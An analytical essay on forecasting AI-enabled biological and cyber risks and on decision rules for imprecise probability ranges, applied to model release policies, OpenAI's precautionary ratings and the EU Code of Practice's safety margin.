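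### Forecasts about biological risk

Researchers have been able to check forecasts about biology directly in a few cases. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing laboratory problems.

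*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval around each median. The width of this interval depends on how many experts were surveyed. Surveying four times as many similar people would make the interval about half as wide, even if none of them knew any more about epidemics, so it doesn't measure how unsure each expert is or how much the experts disagree.

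Most participants expected models to reach the virologists' level after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the Institute tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had reached that level by April 2025.

The next check had the opposite result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of the randomised trial of novices in the laboratory before the results were known.

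| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share completing the tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, and the virologists were furthest off, even though they knew the most about the work. The differences between the groups are noisy, and this was a single trial. But forecasters had expected models to pass a written test later than they did, and then overestimated how much models would help with lab work, so a policymaker can't correct for both errors by shifting every estimate in the same direction.

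The same 77 people also forecast the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. The median was again 0.3 per cent, although a model had by then met the condition that was supposed to raise it to 1.5 per cent. This suggests caution about treating "if a model passes this test, the risk is 1.5 per cent" as a commitment. It does not prove that anyone failed to follow their own conditional forecast, because the two panels were different and the definition of an outbreak was slightly wider.

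Three months later, 65 of them learned the results of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent. The forecasts also moved closer together, but this was partly because the participants had seen one another's answers, the same effect that made Group B look so certain.

The researchers also wanted to record, before the results came out, how each possible result would change people's forecasts of biological risk. This is useful for the first view because anyone can compare the revision a person predicted with the one she makes when the result arrives.

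### Are such numbers fit for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some of these estimates should have no role in policy. There is no class of past events similar enough to human extinction by AI to count, as insurers count accidents, and no theory from which to calculate the risk, as astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for a government to impose burdensome restrictions because of somebody's judgement when equally qualified people differ so widely. They also doubt that skill at ordinary forecasting questions carries over to very rare events.

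Waiting to see what happens would not settle such disputes quickly. If the annual risk of a major epidemic is 0.3 per cent, the chance of a century without one is about 74 per cent. If the risk is 1.5 per cent, the chance is still 22 per cent.

One reply, from the essayist Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), is that a probability was never meant to show how much its author knows. I think he is right about what a probability means, but that means a government also needs to find out how much the author knows before it relies on the estimate.

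Supporters of elicitation also say that refusing to give numbers doesn't avoid the judgement, because a government that does nothing has in effect treated the risk as small. A number at least lets critics find the step they reject. Murray and colleagues note that a prediction of a tenfold increase in damage is easier to prove wrong than a prediction of a "significant" increase, which fits almost any outcome. They still advise against using the exact figures from their nine cyber models for decisions at this stage.

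Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for the claim they chose and weaker for narrower claims about dangerous capabilities, such as whether novices with a certain model can complete a laboratory task. Forecasts on that question were poor, but a trial revealed the errors within months.

### Scoring a single probability

A check needs a rule that compares forecasts with outcomes, and the rule should not tempt people to misreport. Under the Brier score, a person who reports a probability *q* loses (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. If her real credence is *p*, her expected loss is

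*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

She cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when *q* = *p*. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if, as here, an expert gets her best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes.

The score for a forecast of a single attempt doesn't measure how much evidence supports the forecast. An evaluator reports a probability of one third for the next attempt whether she has seen 3 successes in 10 attempts or 33 in 100, so her score is the same in both cases, whether or not the attempt succeeds. But the two records give different probabilities when she forecasts several attempts together. A proper scoring rule can score the probabilities she assigns to each possible number of successes in the next ten attempts. Over many such tests, an evaluator who claimed the support of a hundred attempts when she had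 only ten would score worse. Ordinary scoring rules can therefore check reports of resilience, as long as the attempts can be repeated.

### Scoring a range for a quantity

A range for a quantity that somebody will later measure is also easy to score. A standard rule for a 90 per cent range sets a penalty equal to the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the measured value falls outside it. The share of novices with AI who finished was 5.2 per cent. A forecaster who had predicted between 10 and 45 per cent would have received a penalty of 131, 35 for width plus 96 for the miss. One who had predicted between 2 and 60 per cent would have received only 58. If the result had been 27 per cent, the first forecaster would have had the lower penalty, 35 compared with 58.

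A forecaster can lose points for being wrong or for being vague. The number 20 sets how heavily the total weights errors relative to vagueness, and is 2 divided by the 10 per cent chance of a miss at the 90 per cent level. Parry and colleagues used scores that combine accuracy and informativeness in a similar way to find the best 15 forecasters. Those 15 gave a median forecast of 0.18 per cent for an outbreak before the results, not very different from everyone else's 0.3 per cent.

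The IDEA questions don't fit this rule neatly, because experts choose their own level of confidence. An expert who thinks every value from 0 to 100 equally likely has an expected loss of 95 if she gives a 90 per cent range, but only 75 if she gives a 50 per cent range, for which the multiplier drops to 4. She therefore minimises her expected loss by claiming the lowest confidence allowed. Epidemiologists often use a version that multiplies the total by half the chance of a miss, which instead rewards her for claiming the highest. The analyst has to either fix the level beforehand, which removes the choice that made the four questions attractive, or rescale the experts' ranges herself and score the results.

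### Why no single number can score a range of probabilities

A range is harder to check when it is for the probability of a single event. If an evaluator gives a range of 0.2 to 0.4 for the probability that the next attempt succeeds, the outcome will be 1 or 0, and both lie outside her range. One could collect many events given that same range and check whether 20 to 40 per cent of them happened, but an evaluator who always reported 0 to 1 would pass that test every time.

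Suppose we score a range by whichever end is nearer to the outcome, so that someone who reports a range from *l* to *u* loses (1 − *u*)² if the event happens and *l*² if it doesn't. Reporting 0 to 1 would then never incur a loss, so we add a penalty of *k* per unit of width. With *k* = 0.2, a person with a precise credence of 0.3 minimises her expected loss by reporting 0.14 to 0.67, which makes her look much less certain than she is. With *k* = 0.5, people with precise credences do best by reporting them honestly, but a cautious person whose probabilities run from 0.2 to 0.4 can reduce her worst expected loss from 0.268 to 0.24 by reporting only 0.4 instead of her full range.

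No other charge would fix this. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) that no strictly proper rule for ranges can give its score as a single real number. A short argument shows why, if precise forecasts get the Brier score:

1. Suppose some rule charges the report "0.2 to 0.4" a loss of 0.49 if the event happens.
2. A precise report of 0.3 also loses 0.49 if the event happens, and it loses 0.09 if it doesn't.
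3. If the range loses less than 0.09 when the event doesn't happen, a person with a precise credence of 0.3 does better by pretending to have the range.
4. If the range loses 0.09 or more, the precise report does at least as well whatever happens, so nobody has a reason to report the range.

The same steps work for any range and any loss up to 1. A range that would lose more than 1 if the event happened does worse than a flat report of 0, whether or not the event happens.

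Seidenfeld and colleagues' own solution was to give a report several scores in order of priority, using the later ones only to break ties. They showed that this rewards honesty in people who follow certain cautious decision rules.

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), Anurag Singh, Siu Lun Chau and Krikamol Muandet have the decision-maker first tell the forecaster how they might reduce her range to one probability. In a simple version, the decision-maker announces that they will pick the lower or upper end at random after she reports, then applies a proper scoring rule to that number. A forecaster who accepts the chosen number as her own credence for this purpose does best by reporting both ends honestly. The argument above doesn't apply, because the loss now depends on a random draw as well as the outcome, and because the forecaster lets the decision-maker's rule settle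 her indecision. If she judges the scores in some other way, she may still gain by misreporting.

Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson, in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (2024), score probability ranges relative to a decision problem and a model of how the data arise. Two laboratories with different decisions to make could therefore rank the same forecasters differently without either being mistaken. They also find that proper scoring and calibration, which agree for precise forecasts, can disagree for imprecise ones.

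These methods at best get people to report the range they actually believe. None of them tests whether the evidence justified that range, and no method could do so for a single event. A developer who wants accountable estimates will learn more by asking for probabilities of several related events that tests will soon resolve than by asking for a range on one event that may never happen.

### Rounding, and how officials read confidence

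Expressing a probability vaguely can make it less accurate. Many people do this to signal weak support, because they think a figure such as 37 per cent claims too much. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, rounded them to match common verbal terms, including those that US intelligence analysts use, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or the choice of scoring rule.

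Forecasters could evidently make finer distinctions than those terms allow, even about wars and elections. Rounding makes little difference on any one question, since moving a correct 0.37 to 0.40 adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score. Tournament questions also have clear answers that arrive fairly soon, so forecasters get practice that nobody gets with unprecedented attacks. The evidence supports Lewis's advice to keep the digits and separately describe the basis for the estimate, but it cannot show that the second digit of an estimate about AI-enabled epidemics is meaningful.

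The value of a separate description depends on how readers interpret it. Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser examined this in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), dividing confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how far new information could move the estimate. For example, an evaluator might say that she has tested a model only on undefended networks, that her colleagues' estimates for a defended network range from 3 to 30 per cent, and that next month's test with defenders could halve or double her own estimate of 10 per cent.

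In the first experiment, national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions, and each of the three parts affected their evaluations differently. In the second, people with little forecasting experience could consistently distinguish the three parts when making political forecasts. A label such as "medium confidence" therefore leaves out distinctions that readers would use. Both experiments used surveys, so they show that statements about these parts influence judgements, but not that they improve real decisions.

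Friedman, Zeckhauser and the psychologist Jennifer Lerner reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to wait for further information, than those who received verbal ones. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating. That is a reason to score experts on questions with known answers, as Cooke does, before passing their estimates to anyone who has to act on them.

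## Using weakly supported estimates in decisions

Suppose a developer must either release a model to everyone or restrict it to a few vetted customers. Restriction costs 1 unit in lost business. Release costs nothing unless the first serious attempt to misuse the model succeeds, in which case it costs 20 units. If that attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, release has an expected cost of 20*p*, so restriction has the lower expected cost when *p* is above 0.05.

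The developer runs 20 tests that closely resemble the feared attempt, and the model fails them all. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is 1/22, or 0.045. The expected loss from release is 0.91, so the developer releases the model. Walley's model with *s* = 2 gives a range from 0 to 0.091, which includes the cut-off of 0.05. If the model had failed 200 tests out of 200, the single probability would be 0.005 and the range would run from 0 to 0.01, so both would favour release.

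### Rules for choosing with a range

One cautious rule judges each option by its worst expected result across the credal set. The most worried committee member gives the attempt a 0.091 probability of success, so the worst expected loss from release is 1.82. Restriction always has a loss of 1, so the developer restricts the model. Under this rule, the developer would need 39 failures in a row before releasing the model, compared with 19 under the uniform prior. If the model has never succeeded, the two approaches disagree only when it has failed 19 to 38 times.

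Some people find it excessive to consider only the most worried member's estimate. They can instead give the worst case a weight *w* and the best case the remaining weight, a rule usually credited to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. The loss from release is then 1.82*w*, and the developer restricts if *w* is above 0.55. Ellsberg's rule averages the worst case with a best estimate, weighting the best estimate by the developer's confidence in it. If the best estimate is 0.045, the developer restricts unless that confidence is at least 0.9. The test results don't determine *w* or the confidence level.

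Two other rules only exclude options. Under Levi's E-admissibility, an option is permissible if at least one committee member considers it the best. Under maximality, an option is permissible unless every member prefers the same alternative to it. After 20 failures in 20 tests, some members favour release and others favour restriction, so both rules permit both options.

E-admissibility and maximality can give different results when there are three options. Suppose the developer could also choose a compromise, releasing the model to a wider group of customers, at a cost of 0.6, plus 10 if the attempt succeeds. Members who put *p* below 0.05 prefer full release, and members who put it above 0.05 prefer restriction. E-admissibility excludes the compromise because no member ranks it first. Maximality permits it because the members don't all agree that full release is better than the compromise,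 or that restriction is.

Bradley and Steele (2016) say in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the two rules ordinarily agree when the credal set is closed and convex (it includes its limits and every average of its members). Agreement also depends on the options. If the developer may toss a coin between full release and restriction, the expected loss is 0.5 + 10*p*, which is always 0.1 less than that of the compromise, so maximality excludes the compromise too.

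Bradley and Steele favour maximality because it leaves options unranked when the committee has no preference between them. However, the developer still has to choose. Levi lets a person's values narrow the choice further, and a developer could do this by using the worst case as a tie-breaker.

### Hill's rule about stakes

Under every rule described so far, multiplying both costs by a million would not change the decision. Hill finds this too restrictive and proposes the maxim that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a person needs in a belief before relying on it in a decision. For example, suppose an urn holds 100 black and white balls, at least 10 of them black, and one of two draws was black. Someone might refuse to pay more than $1 million for a bet that pays $10 million on black, yet pay much more than 10 cents for one that pays $1.

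A person therefore uses a larger one of their nested credal sets when the stakes are higher. Hill calls the rule that assigns a set to each decision the cautiousness coefficient. The person then applies an ordinary rule for ranges to that set. The table shows release evaluated by its worst case at the levels from the earlier example, which allow starting opinions worth up to 2, 5 and 20 attempts.

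| Level of confidence | Highest probability after 0 successes in 20 | Highest probability after 0 successes in 200 | Failures in a row needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.045 | 0.005 | 19 |
| Medium | 0.091 | 0.010 | 39 |
| High | 0.200 | 0.024 | 96 |
| Very high | 0.500 | 0.091 | 381 |

If a successful attempt would close one small company for a day, the developer might accept low confidence and release the model after 20 failed attempts. If it would cut off a region's electricity, the developer might require very high confidence and keep the model restricted even after 200 failed attempts.

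Keynes found it "highly perplexing" whether to prefer the better supported of two equal probabilities. On Hill's account, a person should do so when the stakes require more confidence than the weaker evidence can provide.

If a person is more reluctant to bet $1 million on an urn from which she has seen only two draws than on one she knows to be fair, her attitude to money cannot be the whole reason. A defender of single credences can point out that losing $1 million may be more than a million times as bad as losing $1, and that expected utility already allows for this. But that would make her equally reluctant to bet $1 million on either urn.

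Hill's rule also depends on what counts as one decision. A developer with a thousand customers could treat releasing the model to each one as a separate decision with a thousandth of the stakes, accept low confidence every time, and release it to all of them. Someone has to require the developer to add these stakes together, particularly if one theft of the model could affect everyone.

### Elga's pair of bets

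Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people never have ranges, because no rule for acting on them is acceptable. He imagines someone who hears in advance that she will be offered two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

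Anyone who accepts both bets gains $5 for certain, so refusing both is worse whatever happens. A person with a single credence in H never refuses both, because A is attractive if that credence is below 0.6 and B is attractive if it is above 0.4. But if she has a range of credences in H from 0.1 to 0.8, E-admissibility and maximality let her refuse A and then refuse B.

The developer can face the same problem. Suppose an insurer charges 0.9 for a contract that pays 20 if the next attempt succeeds, whether that attempt is a test or real misuse. Releasing the model and buying the contract costs exactly 0.9 whether or not the attempt succeeds, while restricting the model costs 1. But if the developer judges each choice separately by its worst case, it restricts the model because the attempt may succeed and refuses the contract because the attempt may fail, so it pays 1 instead of 0.9.

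Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. One is for a person to bet according to the midpoint of her range. With a range of 0.1 to 0.8, she would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. Elga replies that if her evidence is too unclear to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it is also too unclear to support a price of exactly $45. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* adds Sarah Moss's finding that betting by midpoints may not match any single set of credences. For the marble with three possible colours, each colour would have a midpoint of 0.5, so the midpoints would add up to 1.5.

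Alternatively, refusing bet A might narrow the person's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so she would then accept bet B. Elga objects that this would change her opinion without any new evidence. By the same reasoning, someone who chose to wear a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain.

Someone offered bets A and B in turn might also be required to follow a plan, or refusing both might be irrational even though each refusal is permissible. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B has the same consequences for her whether she has just refused A or was never offered it. He concludes that if she can rationally refuse B in one case, she can in the other.

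#### Replies to Elga

Sahlin and Weirich argue in *Unsharp sharpness* that the worst-case rule avoids the problem if the person thinks ahead, and Elga accepts their point in his errata. Suppose the developer knows that the insurer will offer the contract after the decision about release. The developer will buy the contract if it has released the model, because the contract reduces its worst expected cost from 1.82 to 0.9, but not if it has restricted the model. It therefore compares 0.9 for releasing with 1 for restricting, and releases the model. However, Elga points out that this rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

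Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, and thought that forbidding this would make people's probability judgements too rigid over time. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also defend permissive rules and argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they also argue Elga's reasoning would show that any two goods can be compared, a conclusion that seems too strong. It adds that ranges could correctly describe a person's beliefs even if there were no good rule for making decisions with them.

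That last reply doesn't help a developer who has to decide, but the appeal to plans may help a developer more than it helps Sally. She loses nothing by breaking a private plan, but a company that breaks a published release policy may lose customers or face regulatory action, so its earlier choices change the consequences of its later ones. The company can also remove the problem by judging the release and the insurance together.

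### Paying to avoid information

By Good's theorem, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation for anyone with a single credence. A person without the information must choose the option with the best average result, but if she gets the information first, she can choose the best option given what she learns, so her average result is at least as good.

This can fail when the estimate is a range. In the painted coin example, someone who judged bets by their worst case preferred not to look. Bradley and Steele describe a similar bet on a marble from one of two urns, in which such a person would even pay to avoid learning which urn it came from.

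The developer could also pay to avoid information. Suppose two firms have each written a safeguard, and a coin toss has decided which one protects the model. The probability that an attempt succeeds averages 0.04 across the two safeguards, but could be anywhere from 0 to 0.08 for either one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of 0.8, and restricting it costs 1, so the developer releases it. Now suppose the developer receives a free message naming the firm whose safeguard is in use. Whichever firm it is, the developer would then know only that the probability is between 0 and 0.08. The worst expected cost of release would rise to 1.6, and the developer would restrict the model. It would therefore pay up to 0.2 to leave the message unopened.

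The developer also knows that it would reverse its plan. Before opening the message, it would prefer to commit to releasing the model whichever firm's name appeared, but after reading either name, it would want to break that commitment. Bradley and Steele compare such a person to Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows he will want to go to the sirens when he hears them.

Each committee member would be willing to read the message if she controlled the later decision. A member who thinks the first firm's safeguard fails 8 per cent of the time and the second firm's never fails would release the model only with the second firm's safeguard, reducing the expected loss from 0.8 to 0.5. But she knows that the committee will restrict the model with either safeguard.

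Maximality avoids the most extreme result. After the message, it permits both release and restriction, so the developer can't predict which one it will choose. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality then allows a person to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires her to. They consider this acceptable and say that no rule for ranges does better. A critic can still find it odd that a rational person may pay to stay ignorant when she could read the message and then disregard it.

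### What more tests are worth

Gathering information about a dangerous capability usually takes time or money, so the developer also needs to know how much further tests are worth. Their value is how much they reduce the developer's expected loss. The table gives this value after 0 successes in 20 tests, for a developer with a uniform prior and for one that judges every option by its worst case with *s* = 2.

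| Further tests | Value with a uniform prior | Value under the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.190 | 0.012 |
| 180 | 0.276 | 0.092 |

The developer with a uniform prior is about to release the model, so tests are useful if they reveal danger before the release. One more success would raise the developer's credence to 0.087 and lead it to restrict the model. Perfect knowledge of the success rate would be worth only 0.294, so 180 tests provide most of the possible benefit.

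The developer that uses the worst case is about to restrict the model, so more tests are useful only if they could clear it for release. One more failure by the model would lower the developer's upper probability only to 0.087, which would not change the decision. Twenty more failures would change it, but the most worried committee member thinks there is only about a 26 per cent chance of that. Since her opinion determines the decision under this rule, the developer would place almost no value on the tests. Her most optimistic colleague, who is sure that the model never succeeds, would value the same 20 tests at 1, the full cost of restriction.

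A longer record can reverse the comparison. After 38 failures, one more failure would clear the model for release under the worst-case rule, so another test is worth 0.023 to the developer using that rule. The same test is worth nothing to the developer with the uniform prior, which would release the model even if the test succeeded. A cautious developer therefore does not always want more evidence than a developer with a single credence, and each should seek evidence that could change its decision.

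### "Cannot rule out"

Developers already act on possibilities that they have not confirmed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, calls for stronger safeguards at two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry (*ChatGPT agent System Card*). It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI took the same precaution in February 2026, when it treated a coding model as High in cybersecurity (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*).

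In August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the next level up, Critical. The company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls.

"We cannot rule it out" describes the upper end of a range or, in Shafer's terms, the Plausibility of the capability. An evaluator rules a capability out by collecting enough evidence that it is absent, which lowers its Plausibility. If there is no evidence that the capability is present, the Belief in it is 0, but its Plausibility may still be 1. The table compares two rules, both with *s* = 2. The first restricts a model only if the lower probability of success is above 0.05, and the second restricts it if the upper probability is above 0.05.

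| Test record | Lower and upper probability | Restrict only if the danger is shown | Restrict unless the danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 and 1 | release | restrict |
| 0 successes in 20 | 0 and 0.091 | release | restrict |
| 1 success in 20 | 0.045 and 0.136 | release | restrict |
| 2 successes in 20 | 0.091 and 0.182 | restrict | restrict |
| 0 successes in 200 | 0 and 0.010 | release | release |

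The first rule requires people who fear the model to produce evidence, while the second requires the developer to. Who has the burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, and stops affecting this decision after enough failures. The second rule is the same as the worst-case rule, because its cut-off of 0.05 comes from comparing the harm of restriction with the harm of a successful attack.

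Walley's upper probability stays above 0 after any number of failures, so under a literal reading of "cannot rule out", nobody could ever rule anything out. In practice, a developer who uses the phrase must mean that the upper probability is too high. Unless the developer states its threshold, outsiders can't check whether it holds two models to the same standard.

A precautionary rating also doesn't show that the developer reasons with ranges. Suppose OpenAI could add safeguards that cost 0.2 and prevent the loss completely. The cut-off probability would fall from 0.05 to 0.01, so even a developer with a single credence of 0.045 would add them. When precautions cost little, ordinary expected utility can justify them at a moderate probability. The choice between a range and a single credence matters more when precautions cost a lot, as they may if a developer has to stop work on its best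 model.

### The European Union's safety margin

Developers of the most advanced models can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The experts who led its drafting call it a "voluntary tool" in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who sign the Code agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, to be acceptable, and they must include a "safety margin" in that judgement.

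The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and must take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- The sources of risk, such as improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment.
- The assessment itself, such as tests that fail to bring out all that a model can do, or the past accuracy of similar assessments.
- The safeguards, which people may get around or switch off.

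The European Commission sets no numerical margin and does not require a range. Developers can express risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. A developer with a credence of 0.045 and a cut-off of 0.05 could claim a margin of about 10 per cent. But the developer must also justify the margin to the EU's AI Office, which would be hard if the estimate rested on only 20 tests, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

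A developer could set the margin by halving the cut-off to 0.025 and keeping a single credence. If the model never succeeds, this gives the same decisions as the worst-case rule with *s* = 2, because both require 39 failures in a row. The two methods can disagree after a long record with some successes. With 30 successes in 1,000 tests, the credence is 0.031, which is above the halved cut-off, so the developer would restrict the model. The upper probability is 0.032, which is below the original cut-off of 0.05, so the worst-case rule would allow its release.

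The difference arises because the range narrows as the evidence grows, while a fixed margin stays the same size. This favours the range when the doubt is about the number of tests. But more tests of the same kind don't address the Code's other concerns. After 0 successes in 200 tests, the upper probability is 0.0099. If real attackers might succeed five times as often as testers, it rises to 0.0495, just below the cut-off. If they might succeed six times as often, it rises to 0.059, and the developer should restrict the model. A good margin would therefore have one part that shrinks with further testing and another that shrinks only when the developer improves the tests or the safeguards.

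### Ignorance and paralysis

Critics complain that cautious rules reward ignorance and block everything. Whether a rule rewards ignorance depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator restricts a model only when somebody has shown that it is dangerous, a developer can keep the lower probability at 0 by never testing. If the developer must rule the danger out, an untested model has an upper probability of 1 and stays restricted.

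But the worst-case rule gives a developer no reason to start testing. Before the first test, Walley's committee includes a member who is practically certain that the model will always succeed. She expects no number of tests to lead to its release, so in her opinion the tests are worth nothing. Even a developer with a uniform prior would value 200 tests at only 0.023 before running any. As in the example of the unopened message, the rule can also give a developer a reason to avoid evidence. A regulator who adopts a cautious rule therefore needs to require developers to test as well. The Commission's Code has such a requirement, which includes open-ended testing for unexpected abilities and continued monitoring after release.

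The objection that this approach blocks every release is correct if the developer has to reduce the upper probability to 0, or if its committee includes every possible opinion, however firmly held. No number of failed attempts would then be enough. With a cut-off of 0.05 and *s* = 2, the developer needs 39 failed attempts. Anyone who wants to block a release can still ask for a committee member with a more firmly held opinion, and raising the limit from 2 imaginary attempts to 20 increases the requirement to 381. The developer and its regulator should therefore agree on the committee before they see the results.

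Restriction can also do harm, and a developer that examines the worst case only for release is assuming that restriction is safe. Suppose that network defenders need the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, and that the worst-case loss from withholding it is 2. Release is then the more cautious choice, because its worst-case loss is 1.82.

Developers usually have other options, such as releasing the model with monitoring. If monitoring costs 0.4 and reduces the loss from a successful attempt from 20 to 5, the worst expected cost of a monitored release is 0.85. Both the cautious developer and the developer with a uniform prior then choose a monitored release over restricting the model. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. It said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses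 advanced requests for help with hacking.

None of this helps much with a claim that nobody can test repeatedly, such as that someone will use the model to shut down a hospital. The upper probability may then stay above any reasonable cut-off for years. A developer that follows the cautious rule will have to keep paying for safeguards, or keep the model restricted if no safeguard is good enough, until it finds better evidence or cheaper protection.
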